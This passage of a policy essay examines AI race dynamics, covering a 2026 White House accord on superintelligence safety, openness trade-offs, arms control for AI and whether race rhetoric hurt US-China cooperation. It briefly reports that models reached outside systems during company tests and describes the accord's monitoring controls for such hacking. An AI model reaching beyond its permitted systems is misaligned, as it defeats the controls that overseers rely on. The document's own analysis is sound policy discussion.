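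OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it has recently acted towards its main rival as an ordinary competitor would. Desmarais notes that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February 2026, the day after the Trump administration cut off Anthropic. The Charter did not oblige OpenAI to refuse, because it concerns the last stage before AGI and not government contracts. Still, a company that hopes its rivals will help it finish AGI safely might remember how they behaved when less was at stake.

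### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies made a joint promise. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

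- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The clause on hacking addressed a problem that had already occurred, since three of the companies had recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests.

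In 2017 the Asilomar participants asked AI teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and the accord comes closer to this than anything before it. The race model helps to explain why competitors might accept it. If every team must take the same precautions, they are all slowed equally and the most capable team still wins. A company that is sure the others will take precautions can therefore take them too without falling behind.

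The accord mostly lacks that assurance, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei, who has argued for slower development, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Reuters reported that in early December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for forming the safety teams and hiring the auditors, so it is too early to know how strict the audits will be.

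The companies did not agree to slow down, merge, share their gains or step aside for one another. All six are American, so the accord gives no assurance about Chinese developers, whom American companies often cite as their reason for hurrying. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, OpenAI presented many new products, and Anthropic was reported to be seeking a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

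### Stopping a product and finishing a project

A ban on autonomous weapons requires states to refrain from building them for as long as anyone knows how. The developers who talked about cooperating on AGI mostly wanted to build it, so their cooperation had to last until someone did so safely, and the winner then had to share the result.

The moment of success is more dangerous in the race to AGI than in the weapons race. If a state breaks a weapons treaty, the others can build the weapons too, and fear of this holds the treaty together. But if the first superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can punish a winner who decides to keep everything. The Tokyo participants had asked how to make the winner honour earlier agreements, and in that case there may be no way to do it from outside. The agreement would have to rest on controls that rivals had built into the project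 beforehand or on the winner's character, so trust was a serious proposal.

A single holdout also does different damage in each race. If one country refuses a weapons ban, the others can still keep the weapons off the open market, but a developer that ignores an agreement on AGI and wins because it took fewer precautions may mean that everyone else's restraint achieves nothing. But a developer can do some good alone. OpenAI could have withdrawn without anyone's permission, which would have given a careful leader more time. A state that gives up weapons alone gets the worst score in the payoff table, if the 4 is right.

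The promises also differ in how long they last. States took twelve years to produce a mandate to write a text, but leaving a treaty has diplomatic consequences, and a later government inherits its predecessor's obligations. OpenAI wrote its promise within a few years of its founding and could leave it out of a new statement without consulting anyone. Companies could adopt a treaty-like arrangement and states an informal one, and the White House accord falls between the two. The best arrangement for AGI would probably be one that developers could make quickly and that later became as lasting as a treaty.

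### How open should rivals be?

Openness usually helps arms control. In the payoff example, the treaty becomes stronger when cheating is more likely to be discovered. For AGI, whether openness helps depends much more on what people reveal.

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders announced that they would share their research widely, so that no company would control AI. Scott Alexander objected on his blog that if AGI is dangerous, telling everyone how to build it helps careless people as much as careful ones. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an article for FLI, found people in AI safety divided over openness. Many feared, with good reason in her view, that a few people would gain the power to create AGI and decide its values. With her title, she called for a mixture of open and closed research.

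Bostrom also recommended a mixture, in a paper that Krakovna called thorough. He agreed that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits, but his main fear was that it would intensify the race. If every project can copy the leader's code and ideas, the leader has a smaller margin and less time to spend on safety before another project overtakes it. He therefore favoured projects letting outsiders contribute to their safety work and supervise their plans and goals, without necessarily publishing everything else.

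The 2013 model shows a separate danger, that teams may take more risks if they know how capable their rivals are, even if nobody can copy anything. So a developer that publishes its test scores but keeps its methods secret avoids the danger Bostrom described but may still cause the one in the model. Openness looks better in later models where companies can see each other stop, as Fudenberg and Koh showed.

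OpenAI moved towards Bostrom's position in its Charter. In 2018 it was still publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. Its practice has not become steadily more secretive. In 2019 it was reluctant to release the full version of its language model GPT-2, and Altman now calls that "a misplaced worry".

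Karl Mueller, in the collection by Perry World House and RAND, points out that sharing AI technology may calm a rival's suspicions while improving the rival's ability to attack. A state with nuclear weapons can prove its restraint with little risk of this kind, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one. One possible solution for AI is a bargain in which a leader shares some technology in return for the laggard's restraint, much as states without nuclear weapons received help with civilian reactors. Such a bargain would be hard to strike, because a laggard that is close behind may prefer to try to win, and a leader that is far ahead may see no reason to share.

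### Does arms control suit AGI?

The papers in that collection broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the fullest explanation. They compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely each technology is used across the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from merchant ships, so states can count them. Military and civilian nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector in a power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, and AI is used almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

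They therefore reject the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. To check what a large general-purpose model is for, inspectors might need its algorithms, training data and owner's plans for it. Those are commercial and military secrets, and a state that let inspectors see them could lose more than it gained from its rival's restraint.

Many of their examples are about weapons, so their argument applies beyond AGI. They describe farm drones that an army could quickly adapt for reconnaissance or attack, and commercial drones that became weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. If the dead zone rules out arms control for AGI, it is a serious problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons too. A weapons treaty has the advantage that it can regulate what soldiers do with a machine instead of what the machine can do. Investigators could look for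 breaches after an attack, as they do with other war crimes.

AGI may be easier to check in another respect. Developers train the most advanced models in data centres that satellites can see and that use as much electricity as a town, while the software that lets a drone choose a target fits on a small chip. An agreement to limit large training runs could begin by counting buildings and chips, without anyone reading the code. Vaynman and Volpe are sceptical of control through hardware, because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek built competitive models despite American limits on chip exports. That example is evidence that it is hard to deny chips to an unwilling rival, but it is weaker evidence about whether two willing states could count each other's chips.

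Their own proposal is an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable. Members might give it digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks, and require that people be able to follow how it reaches its decisions. They could refuse to supply outsiders who did not comply, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear technology. Companies would join to get government contracts and keep their access to markets.

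This might help the campaign against autonomous weapons more than it would help with the AGI race. If a drone keeps a readable record of its decisions, its owner can prove that a person chose the target, which is close to what Ryan Gariepy suggested in 2017. But a watermark on military software would not stop a company from skimping on safety in a civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, so that nobody gets a lead worth exploiting. People who feared the AGI race did so mainly because they expected someone to get such a lead.

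Not all the contributors want a slower race. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, who once objected that the 2013 model ignored the rewards for careful companies, now writes that competition is already making companies cut corners. He wants baseline standards, ways to verify that companies meet them, and incentives to comply. The White House accord is a start on the standards, but verification depends for now on auditors the companies choose.

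## Did talk of an AI arms race make cooperation harder?

Talk of an AI arms race has probably made it harder for Americans and Chinese to work together on the dangers of general AI, but the evidence for this is weaker than critics of such talk suggest. Such talk seems to have done little harm to the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, whose supporters helped make the phrase "AI arms race" famous.

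### Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at two Cambridge centres, one studying the future of AI and the other threats to human survival. Both attended the Tokyo workshop of October 2017, as Rosa and colleagues record, and wrote a short paper a month later. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated talk of an AI race as a risk in itself, separate from any actual race. They presented the paper in New Orleans in February 2018, at a conference on AI, ethics and society, where it shared the prize for best paper.

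*AAAI 2018 Notes* (Abel, 2018) records a list of risks from talk of an AI race, from a race itself, and from someone winning it. Talk alone hinders broad debate and consultation about AI, and it can start a real race. In a race, developers may cut corners on safety, and conflict between rivals becomes more likely. If somebody wins, the winner may abuse its power, and others may fight over it. Risk theorists already knew the dangers of racing and winning. The claim about talk was newer, and it implies that even a false story about a race can do harm. For example, a government that thinks it is in a race may decide that it has no time to consult the public about facial recognition.

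Their argument covers the weapons race, the AGI race and other competition over AI. They wrote that people used race rhetoric "sometimes in a military context, but also more broadly". They also cited real changes behind the rhetoric, namely companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI, neither of which involves a weapon. This breadth makes the warning less useful to a policymaker, because the main danger in the race to AGI is that developers cut corners, while the main danger in the military race is armed conflict, and the two need different remedies.

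Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed presenting AI instead as a means to global good, as a field in which rivals cooperate on safety-critical systems, or as something to develop responsibly so that the public can trust it. If people everywhere shared AI's power and benefits, it would matter less who developed it first, which corresponds to lower enmity in the 2013 race model. They wanted researchers to promote these accounts and to lobby policymakers. They also saw a risk in researchers' own enthusiasm, since describing how powerful AI will be might itself be an "information hazard", meaning true information that does harm when it spreads.

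Only the second proposal gives rivals something specific to do together. A defence minister who expects AI to decide the next war can agree that AI should serve the global good and still want to have it first.

By 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh was separating the races more carefully. In the slides for a talk that FLI published, *AGI* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019), he described present-day AI as many competitions with different and changing leaders. He considered AGI still speculative but added that "beliefs matter". At some point AGI might seem imminent, and people might then think there could be only one winner.

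### How belief in a race could start one

The mechanism that worries the critics has four steps:

1. Officials in one country come to believe, perhaps wrongly, that a rival is racing.
2. They speed up their own work by spending more, testing less or keeping more secrets.
3. The rival's officials notice. They cannot tell fear from ambition, so they speed up too.
4. Officials in the first country take this reaction as proof that they were right.

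Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when what one state does to protect itself looks like a threat to another. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) use "hyperstition" for a belief that comes true because people act on it. Essayists in a Cambridge University collection made the same argument, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

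Talk can start this loop only if the rivals' choices depend on what they believe about each other. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma they do not, because each state arms whatever it expects the other to do. Beliefs matter if Russell was right that cheap autonomous weapons make even their owner less safe. In the earlier example, mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each state, arming alone 2.5, arming together 2, and refraining alone 1. A state that sees a 20 per cent chance of its rival arming expects 2.6 points from refraining and 2.4 from arming, so it refrains. If speeches and headlines raise its estimate to 40 per cent, it expects 2.2 from refraining and 2.3 from arming, so it arms. The rival, now facing actual weapons rather than headlines, arms as well, and each state ends up with 2 points instead of 3.

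Talk about the race to AGI can also do damage without changing anyone's estimate of what the rival is doing. According to Transformer, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Anyone he persuades will be more averse to losing to China, and in the 2013 race model such enmity can lead developers to take greater risks.

The loop has a precedent in the "missile gap". Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recalls that in the late 1950s American policymakers began to fear that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States still deployed a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up. The false belief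 did have some basis, since Soviet engineers had launched the first satellite in 1957 and Khrushchev boasted about his missile factories.

### The critics of 2018 and 2019

Most of the critics who followed Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about military AI or about competition between the United States and China in AI as a whole, and few had AGI in mind.

Elsa Kania studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In Lawfare's *Great Power Competition and the AI Revolution* (2017), she set AGI aside as still distant and wrote about stability between armed forces. In Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (April 2018), she accepted that the United States, China and Russia were competing in military robotics and AI, but she thought the phrase "arms race" was too narrow for dealing wisely with AI. She noted that the United States was ahead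 and had begun to use Project Maven's software against Islamic State. In *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition* (Gady, 2020), *The Diplomat* summed up her view as "the fallacy of an AI 'arms race'".

Several critics objected that AI is not a weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz compared it to electricity and the combustion engine. In CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018), he predicted many arms races rather than one, with violent groups as well as states taking part. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he had left open how much states would gain from leading in AI. Being first would bring little advantage if military uses spread quickly from private companies, but a state that fell behind could lose a lot of power if commercial AI proved hard to adapt for war.

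New America's *AI Competition Is Bigger Than the Military* adds that the arms race frame treats AI as one technology, although programs for different tasks need different data and take different amounts of time to develop. Heather Roff, an ethicist who had worked on autonomous weapons, subtitled her 2019 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* "The AI 'Arms Race' Isn't One".

This objection works well against the newspaper headlines of 2018, because a lead in face recognition does not give anyone a lead in steering submarines. It is much weaker against the idea of an AGI race, because AGI would be a single technology that could do most tasks, which is why people want it first.

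Other critics objected to the assumption that one country's gain is another's loss. In November 2018 Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned in *Foreign Affairs* against such "zero-sum thinking" about the whole technological competition between America and China. Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal published "Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race" in *Foreign Policy* in December 2019, and CSET cited it alongside Roff's article.

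*Competition or Cooperation?*, on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the argument that the arms-race mentality comes mainly from a belief that autonomous weapons will give a decisive advantage in war. The argument is that this belief leads countries to keep their research to themselves, and that money for weapons crowds out other uses of AI. The proposed remedy is joint work on climate change, health and disaster response. Such work might build trust, but military leaders who held this belief would still want the weapons.

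Paul Scharre applied the reasoning about AGI developers to armed forces. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), he wrote that the real danger was that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that a country would fall behind. In *Have Strategists Drunk the “AI Race” Kool-Aid?* (2019), Rogers feared that basing policy on a race would leave governments with fewer options.

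### The case for calling it a race

Some officials thought the rivalry was real and that Americans were not taking it seriously enough. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that there might be an AI arms race, "but we are not yet in it". According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon official says America must join an arms race in weaponry* (2018), he thought America's adversaries understood what machine learning could do for them and that it was time America did too. Griffin used the phrase to ask for more investment, whereas the signatories of the 2015 letter had used it to try to prevent a race. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) notes that "arms race" had become a catchphrase for both critics and supporters of military AI.

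The foreword to *A Candle in the Dark* (Nurkin and Rodriguez, 2019), a strategy paper from the Atlantic Council, warned that America would endanger the international order it supports if it gave up its lead in AI. People who gave such warnings could cite as evidence China's plan of July 2017, which set a date for leading the world in AI. Xi Jinping returned to the plan's themes that October. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* describes how Chinese officials also promoted the "fusion" of civilian and military technology as a way to erode America's advantage.

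*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) repeats much of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, but admits that in practice an AI race "has long since established itself". Advocates of racing go further and say that China would race whatever America did, a claim that *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* discusses. If the advocates are right, American talk does not cause the race, and denying that there is one could leave America holding back alone.

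People who warn against a race have to mention it, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh do by putting "An AI Race" in their title, but a warning need not set off the four steps. The 2015 signatories wrote that a race would follow "if any major military power pushes ahead", which gives every power a reason to hold back, whereas someone who says that China is already ahead gives listeners a reason to hurry. A warning about "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons" also leads naturally to a treaty, while nobody could say what a treaty against "the AI race" would prohibit.

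### How American companies used China

In May 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a preprint with three co-authors, about how American technology companies had used the story of a race with China. It is mainly about the race to AGI. One co-author summarised it for Transformer, which is edited by another co-author, Shakeel Hashim. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own view is clear from the title of his article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

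Technology companies and investors used the story of an AI race with China to argue for a range of policies. In 2024 California's legislators were considering SB 1047, a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan, arguing for faster construction of data centres, more AI in government and looser copyright rules.

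In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri calls the bargain behind such arguments the "Regulation Sacrifice". The public would accept some risk to privacy and security now so that its country could gain a lasting lead and impose rules later from a position of strength. Abiri found officials and companies making this argument in both China and the United States.

The evidence on China's aims mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and its economic planners compare AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a committee of Congress in April 2026 that China was running several AI races, to make models efficient, get people to use them and put them into machines. Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI, but one of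 them, Zhipu, has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition. Chan attributes China's different course partly to its shortage of chips and capital. David Feith, who wants to keep China short of chips, cites an estimate that in 2026 the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. We cannot tell from investment figures whether China is uninterested in a race to AGI or whether American export controls have deprived it of the means. Chinese companies are not far behind in any case. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in May 2026 that the US Commerce Department had put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the American frontier.

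### Which policies did the talk change?

Much of the evidence in Transformer's account shows talk and policy occurring at the same time. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Palantir and Scale AI were warning Congress about China and winning contracts. In those years OpenAI also released ChatGPT and Russia invaded Ukraine, where both armies came to depend on drones, so the request might have doubled even without the companies' warnings.

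In one case, talk of an arms race came too late to be a cause. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Trump's adviser David Sacks said R1 proved the president right. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July, so Sacks was using R1 to justify a decision Trump had already made.

Talk of an AI race also failed more often than its critics suggest. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the main reason he gave was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. In 2025 lobbyists said that a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was important for beating China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

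The limits on chip exports to China are harder to judge. Transformer attributes them partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. But the Biden administration imposed them in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and justified them mainly by the chips' military uses. Some officials may still have had AGI in mind, since people who had studied it were working in the government.

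The best evidence of an effect comes from documents in which officials give the race as the reason for a policy. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with a race for "global dominance" and then lists rules to remove. Arbel and Tokson also quote Pete Hegseth's order to put AI into many military systems, in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of an AI system that does not quite do what people intend. Hegseth was therefore giving a military race as a reason to accept the kind of failure that people feared from a race to AGI. The stated reason for a policy can be a pretext, but soldiers and contractors still have to follow the order.

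These documents are about American rules. On cooperation between countries, the critics have mostly anecdotes, though some are telling. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is the reaction we would expect from step 3 of the loop. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, the kind of attack that makes even a meeting politically risky. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) calls China an "all-purpose bogeyman" invoked against slowing down.

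Lost partnerships are not by themselves evidence that talk of an arms race damaged cooperation, because at least one ended amid a dispute about human rights. A chapter from the Hoover Institution mentions agreements that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made in 2018 with two Chinese AI companies, iFlytek and SenseTime. MIT ended its work with iFlytek in 2020, after the American government had blacklisted the company over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang.

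The US and Chinese governments reached some agreements despite talk of an arms race. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI in November 2023. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Race talk does least to explain why CCW members again failed, in November 2026, to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. American and British diplomats already disliked Russell's case for a treaty in early 2015, before the open letter. The military competition began even earlier. In about 2014, according to *The New Arms Race in AI* (Barnes and Chin, 2018), Pentagon planners read estimates of China's military investments with a "palpable sense of alarm" and began looking for new technology in response. Chinese enthusiasm for AI similarly began in response to an event, when a program from Google's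 DeepMind beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in March 2016.

### Copying and the missing finish line

Arbel and Tokson have a more basic objection, which applies to the military, economic and AGI versions of the race alike. They think that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. A country can get ahead but cannot stay ahead, because knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept its methods secret. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A leader that moves faster may therefore speed up its rival too.

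Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips. Those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas people can copy AI by reading papers, querying a model or hiring a rival's staff. A country could make its lead permanent only by using it to conquer or disable its rival, and Arbel and Tokson want politicians who talk of winning to say whether they mean that. They think America should instead aim to make the most reliable and safest AI.

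The weak point is AI that improves itself, which might increase a lead faster than rivals can copy it. Arbel and Tokson expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns and to be limited by hardware and electricity. They may be right, but the possibility has become harder to dismiss since they wrote. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, calls the contest between the United States and China "genuinely first-past-the-post".

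The point about leaks has held up better. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial"-scale distillation, The Next Web reported, meaning that they trained their own models on answers extracted from other companies' models. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges, obtained from its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

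If the accusations are true, they make it harder to call the rivalry a fiction, because companies would not open thousands of false accounts unless they cared about competing. But the accusations do not show that China's government is racing to build AGI. A company with few chips would want to copy a better model to save money, whether or not anyone in Washington talked about a race.

The copying could still make cooperation harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. An American company that hides its best models to prevent copying also hides its progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. When the copying came up in talks in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as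 a standard technique. Talk of a race had not prevented those discussions, but the officials now also had to settle a dispute about the companies' conduct.
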